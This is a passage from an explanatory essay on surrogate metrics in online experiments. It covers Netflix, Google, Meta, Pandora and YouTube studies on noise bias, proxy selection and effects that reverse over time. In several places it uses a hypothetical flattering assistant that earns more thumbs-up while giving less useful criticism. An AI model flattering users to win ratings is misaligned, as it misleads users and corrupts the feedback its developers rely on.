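The near-zero average error does not rule this explanation out. Some versions increased the metric and others reduced it. If the index underestimates both gains and losses, the errors largely cancel in the average.

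Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, found direct evidence that effects develop differently from the outcomes themselves. They used the first 20 days of 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict the effect on day 55. Day 55 is a harder target than Netflix's because it excludes the early days. If surrogacy and comparability both held and the relationships were linear, the weights that predict later outcomes from early ones would also predict later effects from early effects. They tested this and clearly rejected it (p = 0.00002).

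That test cannot show which assumption failed, but surrogacy is an obvious candidate. A permanent product change keeps affecting users after the early measurements end, so two or three weeks of behaviour may not capture its full effect. Hartog and colleagues had only daily averages for each group, so they could not run the index on individual users as Netflix did. As a remedy, they propose learning directly from past experiments how early effects relate to later ones, an approach Google, Netflix and Meta have also pursued.

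### Whether more short tests make up for the misses

Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests could be worthwhile even if they miss a third of the winners. If the index finds 65% of them, Netflix needs 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5 times as many tests, to find the same number. They put the increase at about 53%, but cutting a test from two months to two weeks could free enough capacity for 300% more tests. The argument assumes that additional ideas are as good as the current ones, that the gains from separate launches add up, and that more tests require few extra resources.

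The argument would still hold if the additional ideas were a good deal worse. Suppose 100 long tests produce 100 units of gain and 100 short ones produce 65. If the additional ideas are half as good, each extra short test produces 0.325 units, and Netflix needs about 108 extra tests to recover the missing 35. If it could run 300 extra tests, ideas 18% as good would be enough. The true loss may also be smaller than 35 units, because large effects are easier to detect and the missed winners probably had small ones.

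The assumption about costs is more doubtful. Engineers have to build every version, and Netflix would also have to maintain the launches based on the index, about a fifth of which showed no clear benefit at two months.

*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026), also from Netflix, reaches a similar conclusion about how many users each test needs. The better a company's proxy metric, the more tests it should run, with fewer users in each. In Chou's model, the average return per user falls as a test grows, so spare users are more valuable in a new test than in an existing one, unless the company sets a very strict threshold for launching. But the model draws every test's effect from the same distribution, so Chou, like Zhang and colleagues, assumes that running more tests doesn't deplete the supply of good ideas.

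### What experts from 15 platforms concluded

The Netflix study covers one kind of change at one company. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) takes a wider view, based on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Its authors include staff of Pinterest, Google, Meta, Uber, Airbnb and Booking.com. The organisers drafted propositions from published evidence and their own experience, discussed them with the participants for eight hours, and kept refining them with participants afterwards. The paper records informed opinion, much of it from people who have seen experiments their employers never published. It is not fully independent of the Netflix work, because its authors include Chou and Nathan Kallus, an author of the 200-test study.

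Their main example is using a week of data to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months later. They note that chatbot makers may face a similar problem when they adjust a language model or its system prompt.

Most participants thought effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. They suspected that published research exaggerates the problem because reversals make interesting papers. But they expected more reversals in some areas, such as content quality, pricing, and aggressive attempts to make money from games.

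Sigerson and colleagues cite Netflix's 95% agreement as evidence that signs usually persist. That figure is weak evidence about signs, because in most of the matching decisions neither result justified a launch. The absence of significantly harmful launches is better support. Sigerson and colleagues also cite a 2012 report by Microsoft researchers, who could not find an experiment in which a significant effect had become significant in the opposite direction.

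Participants also found the simplest autosurrogate, the short-run effect on the metric of interest, often hard to beat. They judged it mainly by whether it led to the same decisions. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that this may be an easier standard than accuracy, and add that Netflix's high agreement limits how much a more elaborate index could improve. But a better index could still recover some of the 37 missed winners. Even so, many participants preferred simple surrogates, because managers lose trust in an index when nobody can explain why it moved.

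For some outcomes, an autosurrogate is a poor choice or does not exist. Monthly active users, for example, has no obvious equivalent in a one-week test. Travel bookings are so infrequent that a platform needs other signs of interest. Early revenue can mislead when a change raises revenue now but reduces engagement. A radically new product may not resemble anything in the older data.

Two months may also be too short a benchmark. Participants from social media reported that the effect of a ranking change on daily users can take about a month to reach half its eventual size. If such an effect approaches its final size exponentially, its average is about 15% of that size over the first 14 days and 47% over 63 days. The sign would be right, but a company weighing the benefit against a cost could still make the wrong decision after two months.

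For this reason, the participants considered even a few long experiments very valuable for checking an index. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that "there is simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". They also warn that companies tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large, especially when they are obviously bad. The remaining long experiments therefore provide better evidence about moderate improvements than about serious harm.

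A company may not notice that its index is wrong, even when it has some long-term outcomes to check against. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, shows this with a retailer's email experiment on 64,000 customers. Chen hid the purchases of a random share of customers and estimated the campaign's effect with a surrogate index. The estimate was off by 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer only 7% of the time. Chen then compared the index with an estimate that used the known purchases to correct its predictions. This check flagged a problem in only 11% of random splits of the data, though it did detect the failure in an advertising dataset with 14 million users.

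Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that little published evidence supports the view that reversals are rare. Long experiments are expensive, so companies usually reserve them for their most important changes, and few publish the results systematically. Sigerson and colleagues call on researchers to also catalogue how the effects of ordinary changes develop over time.

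## Google, Netflix and Meta: learning surrogates from past experiments

The analysts in Riverside and at Netflix built their indices by comparing people, measuring how much longer those with strong early records kept working or watching. A company that has run hundreds of experiments can compare experiments instead. Each experiment is one point on a scatterplot, with the estimated effect of a change on an early measurement on one axis and its estimated effect on the long-term outcome on the other. The slope of the line through the points shows how much long-term effect has usually come with one unit of early effect. To predict the long-term effect in a new experiment, an analyst multiplies its early effect by that slope.

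This approach is attractive because randomisation deals with confounding. Both arms of an experiment have, on average, the same share of people with plenty of free time, so free time can't explain why changes that raised viewing also raised retention. Economists call random assignment, used in this way, an instrumental variable because it changes the surrogate and is unrelated to the hidden causes. The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues brought together broadly agreed that companies should learn surrogates from experiments rather than from observed behaviour whenever they can.

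All this holds for the true effects of past changes, but a company has only estimates of them. On large platforms, the effects are often small compared with the errors in the estimates.

### Why plain regression fails when effects are small

As in the Netflix tests, a chance surplus of heavy viewers in one arm makes the estimated early and long-term effects both too high, and a shortage makes both too low. Across many experiments these errors line up and produce a slope of their own. With one surrogate,

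fitted slope = (covariance of true effects + covariance of noise) / (variance of true early effects + variance of their noise)

Suppose a surrogate is useless, so the true slope is 0. The true early effects have a variance of 1, the noise in their estimates has a variance of 4, and the noise in the early and long-term estimates has a covariance of 2. The regression gives

(0 + 2) / (1 + 4) = 0.4.

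The regression would estimate a slope of 0.5 if the true slope were 0.5, and 0.34 if the true slope were −0.3. So it barely distinguishes a good surrogate from one that moves in the opposite direction to the long-term outcome.

*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows that running more experiments of the same size only makes the wrong answer more precise. Larger experiments help because adding users reduces the noise. With four times as many users in each experiment, the useless surrogate's slope falls from 0.4 to 0.25, and with a hundred times as many, to about 0.02.

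The slope of 0.4 is a weighted average of the true slope, 0, with a weight of one fifth, and the slope in the noise, 2/4 = 0.5, with a weight of four fifths. An analyst would find the same slope as in the noise by comparing individual users within one arm. This is the confounded correlation that the experiments were meant to replace, and the scatterplot of experiments mostly reproduces it when effects are small.

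The noise can hide a negative relationship between the effects. Bibaut and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which can raise clicks and reduce purchases even when people who click more also tend to buy more.

They also found the problem in Netflix's data. They took 96 comparisons between a new version and a control group, and drew smaller samples of users from each. The slope between effects on a short-term metric and effects on a long-term one was about 50% steeper with one million users per experiment than with 15 million. The changes tested were the same at both sizes, which suggests that noise caused the difference.

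A company can check for this with its own records. Sigerson and colleagues suggest randomly reshuffling which users count as treated in each past experiment, then estimating the effects again. None of these placebo experiments has a true effect, so any slope across them comes from noise. In the example above, that slope would be 0.5. The estimated early effects have a variance of 5 in the real experiments and 4 in the placebo ones, so the changes being tested account for only a fifth of the variation in the real experiments.

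### Removing the shared noise

One remedy is to randomly split the people in each experiment into two halves. The true effect is the same in both halves, but their errors are unrelated because they contain different people. An analyst can then relate the early effect in half A to the long-term effect in half B, which removes the noise covariance of 2.

That step alone leaves another error. The early effects in half A are still noisy, in fact noisier than before, because each half has only half the users. Their variance is now 1 + 8 = 9, so a true slope of 0.5 would appear as 0.5/9, or about 0.06. The analyst therefore has to use both halves in the denominator as well. If the effects average zero across experiments,

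slope = average(early effect in A × long-term effect in B) / average(early effect in A × early effect in B)

With many experiments, the numerator approaches the covariance of the true effects and the denominator approaches the variance of the true early effects, which is 1. The formula then gives 0 for the useless surrogate and 0.5 for the good one.

Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, explain why this works. Multiplying two averages taken over the same *n* people gives a result that is off, on average, by the covariance of the two measurements divided by *n*. Multiplying averages taken over different people avoids this bias.

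The jackknife applies the same idea without cutting the sample in half. It pairs each user's long-term outcome with the average surrogate of everyone else in the same arm, so one user's random variation never affects both numbers in a pair. Doing this for millions of users takes a lot of computing. In their 2023 paper, Bibaut and colleagues propose a cross-fold version, which divides each arm into a few groups, called folds, and pairs the average outcome in each fold with the average surrogate in the others. For this calculation, the company only has to store each fold's averages, not individual records.

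The 2024 jackknife paper extends the method to curved relationships and tests it on simulated data. Curves are harder to learn because 50 experimental arms give only 50 average outcomes, which many curves can fit. The data determine the prediction for a new change only if the change's distribution of early results is a weighted combination of the distributions in past experiments. In simulations that met this condition only approximately, a correction in the method reduced the error, but the estimates did not appear to converge on the right answer as the number of experiments grew.

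Netflix also uses a simpler remedy: subtracting the noise. The company can estimate how two metrics vary together across millions of users, and from that calculate how much noise an experiment of a given size contains. The method assumes that the noise per user is the same in every experiment. In the example, subtraction gives (2 − 2) / (5 − 4) = 0. Bibaut and colleagues report that subtraction removed about 63% of the bias in the covariance between the short-term and long-term effects, measured by the median. But their benchmark was the same correction applied to the full experiments, so the figure shows that the method gives consistent results at different sample sizes and isn't an independent test of accuracy.

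How much this matters depends on the metric. In 15 Netflix tests that Chou analysed, the standard deviation of the estimated effects on clicks was about 12 times their standard error. Noise therefore made up less than 1% of their variance, and the split-sample slope was close to the plain one. A newer paper, *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026), argues that the noise has some use, and its subtitle calls correlated sampling error "rank-informative" for choosing proxy metrics. That is a weaker claim than saying the noise helps get the slope right, and it could fail in cases like clickbait.

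#### Effects that bypass the surrogate

Removing noise doesn't remove effects that bypass the surrogate. Bibaut and colleagues compare subtraction with limited information maximum likelihood, which rescales the scatterplot until the noise is equal in every direction and then finds the line closest to the points. In simulations of small experiments, it was more precise than subtraction as long as the changes affected the outcome only through the surrogates. When some of the effect bypassed them, it converged on a wrong slope. Subtraction still gave the right slope in those simulations because the size of the bypassing effect was unrelated to the size of the effect on the surrogate. Even then, the slope predicts only the part of the long-term effect that passes through the surrogate.

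A flattering assistant would violate that condition, because adding praise would increase thumbs-up and also replace more of the useful criticism. In the invented example from the first section, thumbs-up rose by ten points and later endorsement fell by one, a slope of −0.1. If all of a company's past experiments had varied flattery in this way, the regression would find roughly that slope. That slope would predict the effect of the next flattering version well, although it wouldn't measure the effect of the click itself. But if the next version got more thumbs-up by being more accurate, the prediction would probably have the wrong sign, because the slope depends on the kind of change as well as on the surrogate.

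### Sensitive metrics and aligned metrics

Even with a correct slope, a company still has to choose a surrogate. The short-term version of the main metric is usually the closest to what the company wants, but it may be too noisy to show an effect. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, measured this trade-off at Google with 70 metrics in more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system, where the main metric was daily active users. They defined a metric's sensitivity as the share of experiments that had a statistically significant effect on it, and its alignment as the correlation between the experiments' effects on it and their long-term effects on daily active users. More sensitive metrics tended to be less aligned. The short-term count of daily active users was the best aligned and the least sensitive.

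They then searched for the Pareto front, the set of weighted mixtures of metrics whose sensitivity can't be improved without reducing alignment, or vice versa. The search divides the possible range of sensitivity into 14 bands and finds the best-aligned mixture in each. The team then chooses among these mixtures, partly on product grounds.

Zito and colleagues tested one such mixture on more than 500 experiments from the following six months. It showed significant effects 8.5 times as often as the short-term count of daily users. When the long-term effect on daily users was significant, the mixture detected it 72% of the time, against 40% for the short-term count. The mixture was never significant in the opposite direction in this set, and in the team's other analyses this happened in fewer than 1% of experiments.

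These results are strong for a team that mainly wants to notice improvements sooner. They are weaker evidence about the long term, because "long-term" here means the last week of a 30-day experiment. If effects on daily users take about a month to reach half their eventual size, as the workshop's social media experts reported, much of the effect would appear only after the experiment ended. Zito and colleagues also measured alignment using estimated effects, and acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell correlated noise from correlated effects. Their method balances sensitivity against alignment but doesn't correct the alignment for shared noise.

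#### Why the best surrogate depends on the size of the experiment

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, also at Google, combine the two considerations in one number. Their "proxy quality" is the correlation between the effect a team will observe on the surrogate and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

quality = alignment / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects on the surrogate)

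Alignment here means the correlation between the true effects on the surrogate and the true effects on the long-term outcome. Suppose return visits have an alignment of 0.8, but in a small experiment their noise variance is nine times the variance of their true effects. Clicks have an alignment of 0.4, and their noise variance equals the variance of their true effects. Return visits then have a quality of 0.8/√10 = 0.25 and clicks 0.4/√2 = 0.28, so clicks are the better surrogate. With ten times as many users, the figures are 0.58 and 0.38 and return visits are better, so the best surrogate can depend on the size of the experiment.

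Finding the best mixture of several metrics is the same problem as choosing an investment portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio, which is return relative to risk. A metric's covariance with the long-term effect takes the place of the return, and the variation in its measured effects, including noise, takes the place of the risk. A team gains little by giving large weights to two metrics that measure nearly the same thing, just as an investor gains little by holding two shares that always move together.

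To estimate the inputs, Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the true effects in all experiments come from one joint normal distribution. They account for the noise in each experiment and infer the covariance of the true effects from the remaining variation. The variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the number of users, so a team can set the weights before a new experiment starts, once it has chosen the experiment's size.

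They tried this on 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system, using three metrics that experts considered relevant to long-term satisfaction. They repeatedly fitted the weights on three quarters of the tests and evaluated them on the rest. The "proxy score" in the table is the number of tests in which the surrogate and the long-term outcome were both significant in the same direction, minus the number in which they were significant in opposite directions, scaled so that the best possible score is 1.

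| Surrogate | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mixture, weights depend on experiment size | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Earlier mixture, fixed weights | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Metric 1 | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Metric 2 | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Metric 3 | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

Mixing metrics clearly beat using any one of them, since metric 1 rarely moved and metric 2 often moved when the long-term outcome did not. Adapting the weights to the size of the experiment improved the result slightly. But a quality of 0.302 is low in absolute terms. By the paper's formula for normally distributed effects centred on zero, a correlation of that size means that the surrogate's measured effect has the same sign as the true long-term effect in about 60% of experiments, compared with 50% by chance. Many of those experiments have true effects so close to zero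 that their sign hardly matters, so decisions based on significant results should do better. However, as Tripuraneni and colleagues point out, the proxy score compares the surrogate with an estimated long-term effect rather than the true one, so shared noise can make a surrogate look better than it is.

#### When the main metric is available too

Sometimes a team can measure the main metric by the end of the experiment but can't measure it precisely. Chou asks how much weight to give it against a proxy metric. His rule launches a change when a weighted average of the two effects is significantly positive, and chooses the weights that produce the largest expected gain in the main metric. For all but small experiments, they are approximately proportional to

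(Σ + (1 + *z*²) × 2Ω/*n*)⁻¹ Γ

Σ is the covariance matrix of the true effects on the proxy and the main metric, and Γ lists each metric's covariance with the true effect on the main metric. Ω is the noise covariance per user, *n* is the number of users in each arm, and *z* is the threshold for significance. When *n* is small, the noise term is large and shifts weight towards the more precise metric. As *n* grows, the noise term shrinks towards zero and the weight moves entirely to the main metric. With the values in Chou's simulations, the formula puts about 93% of the weight on the proxy at 1,000 users per arm and about 11% at 20,000.

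At Netflix, Chou applied the rule to a group of 15 tests with 50 arms, with plays as the main metric and clicks as the proxy. About 60% of the arms had a significant effect on clicks, but only 25% had one on plays. Below about two million users per arm, the rule used clicks alone. At the typical size of five million, it put 52% of the weight on clicks and 48% on plays, and at 25 million it put about 90% on plays. The weights depend on the units used for the two effects, so the shift from clicks to plays is more informative than any single figure. Based on the model rather than on results after launch, Chou estimates that the mixture would produce a larger gain than either metric alone at every arm size in the data.

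His simulations also show a danger in relying on the proxy alone. As the experiment grew, the proxy-only rule more often launched changes that had no effect on the main metric, unless the two metrics were perfectly aligned. A change can affect clicks without affecting plays, and a larger experiment detects the effect on clicks more reliably. For the same reason, an assistant maker that judged new versions only by thumbs-up would not reduce this risk by testing them on more users.

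### Too few long experiments, and a biased selection of them

All these methods need past experiments that ran long enough to measure the long-term outcome. To learn an index of ten surrogates from experiments alone, a company needs at least ten experiments, and many more for a precise estimate. Sigerson and colleagues say that many organisations have too few. One response is to use only the experiments with the strongest effects, which contain relatively little noise, but then the slope depends on outliers and may not apply to ordinary changes. Another is to drop the noisiest surrogates, which causes bias if they carry an important part of the effect.

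According to Sigerson and colleagues, Meta uses experiments as instrumental variables to build a regularised model that predicts the long-term effects of new experiments. Regularisation holds a model's weights close to zero unless the data support larger ones. This makes it possible to estimate more weights than the experiments could otherwise determine, but it introduces some bias. Day and colleagues (2026) describe Meta's work in a case study on learning robust long-run surrogate metrics.

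Long-running experiments are also a biased sample, because companies cut short those with very large effects. Anyone using a slope learned from the rest has to extrapolate to early effects larger than any in the data, and to assume that the surrogate predicts losses as accurately as gains.

Expert judgement can distort the slope even among moderate effects. Suppose the long-term effect of a change is the sum of two independent effects: its early effect, and the effect of a quality that the surrogate doesn't capture but an experienced team can see. Each is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the true slope is 1. The team stops only those experiments in which both are −1. Among the rest, changes with an early effect of +1 have an average long-term effect of 1. Changes with an early effect of −1 continue only if the other effect is +1, so their average is 0. The estimated slope is therefore 0.5,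 half the true value, and correcting for noise would not fix this.

In many long experiments, the treatment also changes during the test. If a team keeps improving a new interface over a year-long test, the early effect comes from the first version, while the long-term effect comes from all the versions combined.

Participants in the workshop generally thought a surrogate works only within one class of change, so an index learned from notification experiments could badly mislead a team that changes a ranking algorithm. At least one disagreed and thought broader measures could serve several classes. Sigerson and colleagues suggest grouping experiments by the mechanism they affect, which could reconcile the two views. This grouping would also separate the flattering versions of an assistant from the more accurate ones, if someone could tell them apart in advance.

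Even within a class, the relationship can change over time. Tripuraneni and colleagues found no significant evidence of this in their tests, but they warn that their method may do badly where effects are unstable. Zito and colleagues refit their surrogate every five or six months. They also recommend a holdout group that receives none of the changes launched on the surrogate's evidence, to check whether those changes together improved the main metric.

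A team can also break the relationship between a surrogate and the long-term outcome by optimizing for the surrogate. One workshop participant described a company that finds, in past experiments, that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. The team then starts sending users a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but the past experiments had raised it in other ways, so the slope estimated from them is no reason to expect more activity on day 60.

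## Advertisements, notifications and clickbait: effects that changed over time

A surrogate can mislead even when nobody games it, because an experiment may end before users have finished responding to a change. Google's search-advertising team found this when it varied the number of ads on a results page. Extra ads increase clicks the same day, but people who repeatedly see poor ads gradually stop looking at ads. The team calls this ads blindness. It calls the opposite effect, in which people become more willing to click after good experiences, sightedness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how the team measured both.

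### How Google separated learning from the immediate effect

Running an A/B test for longer did not work, because the learned change in behaviour is small and the immediate effect of extra ads varies with the seasons and with other updates to the ad system. If the gap between the groups changes, an analyst can't tell whether the users or the ads have changed.

One solution was to stop the treatment after a few months and show both groups the same page. Any remaining difference in clicking then had to come from what people had learned from the earlier ads. This method was reliable, but it gave a result only after the test was over.

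To follow learning while it happened, the team added a group that saw the new version for a single day. Google drew this group afresh each day from a large pool of browsers that otherwise received the ordinary page. Both it and the long-exposed group saw the same ads on that day, so only their past experience differed. In an invented example, users of the ordinary page make 100 ad clicks per thousand searches. Users who see extra ads for one day make 110, and users who have seen them for three months make 98:

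immediate effect = 110 − 100 = +10

learned effect = 98 − 110 = −12

total effect = 98 − 100 = −2

A short A/B test would measure something close to the +10.

In ten changes to ad load and ranking, the learned effect levelled off along an exponential curve, and a single learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well:

learned effect after time *t* = *L* × (1 − e^(−λ*t*))

Here *L* is the eventual size and λ is the learning rate. An analyst who knows λ from earlier studies can scale up an early reading to estimate *L*. This is riskier when learning is slow. Learned effects on mobile phones were still growing after many weeks, according to a passage that Sigerson and colleagues quote.

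The team also found measurements that predicted learning before it happened. Its conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), attributes blindness and sightedness to the quality of the ads that users had seen or clicked before, as measured by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they led to. Google could measure both in a short test. But each data point for the predictive model required a study of about three months, so the team had few of them. It also found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict than the effects of changes to the ads.

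Google identified users by browser cookies, which people can delete, so the long-exposed group might have become unrepresentative. Hohnhold and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect such a bias to be related to ad quality. They also checked that stronger treatments produced larger effects.

In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to take account of the long-term impact of showing each ad. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the team reports that both users and the business benefited. An internal presentation by Google (2023), now public as an exhibit in the US antitrust case against the company, gives the auction's formula:

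long-term value = bid × predicted click rate − β

The first part is the expected revenue from showing the ad, and β is a charge for the ad blindness it may cause. If an advertiser bids $2 per click and 3% of viewers are expected to click, the expected revenue is 6 cents per showing. With a β of 7 cents, the ad isn't worth showing.

The slides also describe a set of changes called Melting Pot, which raised these charges and greatly reduced the number of ads. Revenue per thousand searches fell sharply at first and recovered after several weeks, and total revenue recovered after several months. This pattern supports the team's published account, and it comes from slides that were not written for the public. But higher charges also raise the prices advertisers pay, so it isn't clear how much of the recovery came from users clicking more.

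### Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment

At Pandora, an American internet radio service, even three months would have been too short. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with almost 35 million listeners that ran from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to nine levels of advertising, with three, four or six breaks an hour and between one and two ads per break. Some slots went unsold, and the experiment covered only the mobile app, so the groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour on average.

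In the final month, the group with the most ads listened 2.9% less than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened 1.8% more. A 10% increase in advertising reduced listening by about 0.2% at the start and by 0.7% at the end, and the effect levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. Pandora phased in the treatment over six weeks, but these figures adjust for the number of ads people heard, so the gradual start does not by itself explain the threefold growth in the effect.

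Of the decline in listening, 42% came from active listeners tuning in on fewer days, 40% from people who did not use Pandora at all in the final month, and 18% from shorter listening on active days. A surrogate based on session length would have missed most of the harm. The number of active days moved in the right direction from the beginning, but analysts would have had to know to multiply the early effect by three to estimate the size of the long-term effect.

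How long an experiment must run for its effects to settle depends on the outcome measured. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2024) reports a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users. The effect on listening again took more than a year to settle, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months.

A threefold error would not necessarily change the decision. If Pandora could fill 10% more ad slots at the same price, it would still play about 9% more ads after a 0.7% loss of listening. Whether that would be profitable depends on costs and ad prices that Goli and colleagues had agreed not to discuss.

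Heavier advertising does not harm every outcome, either. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* compared Facebook users who saw ads with a holdout group that had seen none for years, and found no detectable difference in how much they valued the service. The valuations came from incentivized choices, but the survey covered only current users, so it left out anyone the ads had already driven away.

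#### What Pandora's ordinary records would have shown

Goli and colleagues then asked whether Pandora could have done without the experiment. They tried several standard methods on data from only the control group, 18 million listeners whose ad load varied for ordinary commercial reasons.

| Method | Estimated change in listening hours per extra ad per hour |
|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% |
| Comparing listeners with different ad loads | −3.5% |
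| Same comparison, adjusted for age, postcode and earlier use | −6.3% |
| Using differences in advertisers' demand between ages and cities | −11.5% |
| Following the same listeners over 20 months | −6.6% |

The last method covers only people who were already active in May 2014, for whom the experiment gives −2.3%. The method's estimate for days of listening was much closer to the experimental result (−2.4% against −2.1%).

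One likely cause of the error is a limit on how often the same person can hear a campaign. People who listen for many hours run out of ads, so they hear fewer ads per hour. Heavy listening therefore causes a low ad load, but in the records it looks as if the reverse is true. Adjusting for more background variables made the estimate worse, and an analyst without the experiment could not have known this.

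In the experiment, each extra ad per hour raised the share of listeners paying for the ad-free version by 0.14 percentage points. Estimates from ordinary records had the wrong sign. In them, more ads led fewer people to subscribe, perhaps because irritated listeners never formed a habit. These estimates measure the effect of ads directly, so their error doesn't test surrogate indices. But an index learned from ordinary records also relies on background facts to remove confounding, and in this case some very detailed background facts failed to remove it.

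### Reversals at Facebook, YouTube and Bing

Unlike in Pandora's experiment, the early effect in Facebook's test of sending users only a few notifications had the opposite sign from the long-term effect. Time spent fell at first, as one would expect, since notifications prompt people to open the app. Meta's data scientists suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more, so they ran the test for a year. They report in *Analytics at Meta* (2023) that use gradually recovered and ended higher than with the usual notifications. A team that looked only at early use would have cancelled the change.

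Better measurement can sometimes avoid the early loss. Instagram used to select notifications by the predicted chance of a click, but someone who taps a notification may have been about to open the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes a newer model that estimates how much difference each notification makes. Using this model, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

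Facebook also kept a random group of users whose feed had fewer of the usual penalties for low-quality posts. Removing the penalties for clickbait and for pages built mainly to carry ads made the most difference. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that this group was more active than other users by most measures after one month, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but less active after two years. The one-month result comes from an internal Facebook document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, so they may not use exactly the same measure of activity.

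YouTube made the opposite change and lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. The source is YouTube's Cristos Goodrow, quoted in a 2017 book by the investor John Doerr.

Google's split between immediate and learned effects can explain such a reversal. Suppose that demoting tabloid videos immediately reduces watch time by 1%, because people click on them when they see them. Suppose also that the better selection eventually adds 1.5% as viewers come to trust the home page, with half of this gain arriving in the first month, half of the remainder in the second, and so on. The total effect is then about −0.4% after three weeks, zero after seven weeks and +0.3% after three months. The shrinking loss, from 0.6% after two weeks to 0.4% after three,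 would be some warning of the reversal, but an experiment would have to be very large to distinguish so small a change from noise.

Microsoft deliberately worsened search results for some Bing users. Sigerson and colleagues quote the finding that these users put more effort into refining their queries, gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A team that counted searches as engagement could have mistaken the extra effort for an improvement. The number of searches needed to finish one task would have correctly indicated the harm, because a higher number means worse results. The surrogate paradox did not require any effect to change sign in this case, only that one measure rise while another fell.

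In most of these cases the best early warning would have been a measure of quality that did not depend on clicks or viewing. Many of the practitioners Cunningham and colleagues consulted had found that content with higher quality scores tended to get less engagement, but they generally believed that using many kinds of quality score in ranking improves long-term retention. An index built from engagement alone would count some posts as successes even though users say they dislike them. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

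### Pinterest's badges and the fading of novelty

Some effects shrink with time. When Pinterest tested badges, the small markers on an app's icon that signal something new inside, the number of daily users initially rose by 7%. The gain fell to 2.5% over the course of the test, which ran for more than a year. The natural explanation is novelty, since people open an app to see what a new badge means and some later learn to ignore it.

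If the goal was daily use, launching the badges on the early evidence would still have been right, but a forecast based on that evidence would have been almost three times too high. One platform at the workshop leaves out the first few days of data, which removes the effect of the most short-lived curiosity but would not help with users who take months to lose interest.

An effect can also grow without changing sign. More varied recommendations on YouTube's home page raised the number of people who watched at least one video a day, and the gain was still increasing after more than four months.

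### Whether reversals are rare

These cases weren't chosen at random, so they can't settle whether the workshop's experts were right to think reversals are rare. The cases are surprising, and some are also good publicity, because in both the notification and YouTube stories a company gives up short-term use for the sake of its users and is rewarded for it. The clickbait result is harder to dismiss as publicity, since it shows that Facebook's ordinary measures of activity had favoured clickbait.

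Other long experiments have found effects that lasted. According to Cunningham and colleagues, several platforms have kept some users on a feed sorted mainly by time instead of predicted engagement, and those users still spent much less time on the platform months or years later.

But the evidence that reversals are rare comes largely from tests too short to detect slow ones. Netflix compared results at two weeks and two months, which could not reveal a reversal that takes a year. Sigerson and colleagues say that experiments typically last between three days and three months. Large platforms also run at least 10,000 experiments a year, so if only 1% of the effects eventually reversed, that would be at least 100 reversals a year on each platform.

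The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the experts made an exception for changes to content quality or relevance, and all the reversals at Facebook and YouTube involved such changes. The low overall rate may well hold for ordinary adjustments to a ranking algorithm. Flattery changes the quality of an assistant's answers, so the clickbait experiment is a closer precedent for it than the average A/B test is.

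## YouTube: predicting how viewers would answer a satisfaction survey

A platform can measure quality without relying on clicks by surveying its users. YouTube asks a small share of viewers to rate a video and trains a model to predict how everyone else would have rated it. YouTube then uses the predictions to help decide which videos to recommend.

### From clicks to valued watch time

Cristos Goodrow, who spent more than a decade building YouTube's recommender, gives its history in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). In 2011 his team realised that people who clicked on a video often didn't watch it. For example, a video titled as highlights of a Wimbledon match might just show someone in a bedroom talking about it. YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%.

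Watch time also counts viewing that people don't find worthwhile. Goodrow admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore introduced "valued watchtime", which counts only the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars out of five. In a 2017 Reuters report republished by Arab News, YouTube engineers said they wanted to prevent the bad feeling that follows hours of uninspired viewing. Answering questions from YouTube users, Goodrow called satisfaction the recommender's most important consideration after responsibility, YouTube's term for limiting harmful and misleading videos (Tubefilter, 2021).

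### How a few ratings become a prediction for everyone

Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, describe how such a system works at Google. They don't name the platform, but a later YouTube paper uses a similar measure of satisfaction. The platform sends surveys to all kinds of users equally, and in each survey the user rates one item from their recent history. Only about 2% of people respond, so there are thousands of clicks and views for every rating.

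The ratings contain information that behaviour doesn't. In more than two million rated interactions, people who gave higher ratings had typically watched or read more of the item. But people who had watched or read the same share of an item often rated it very differently.

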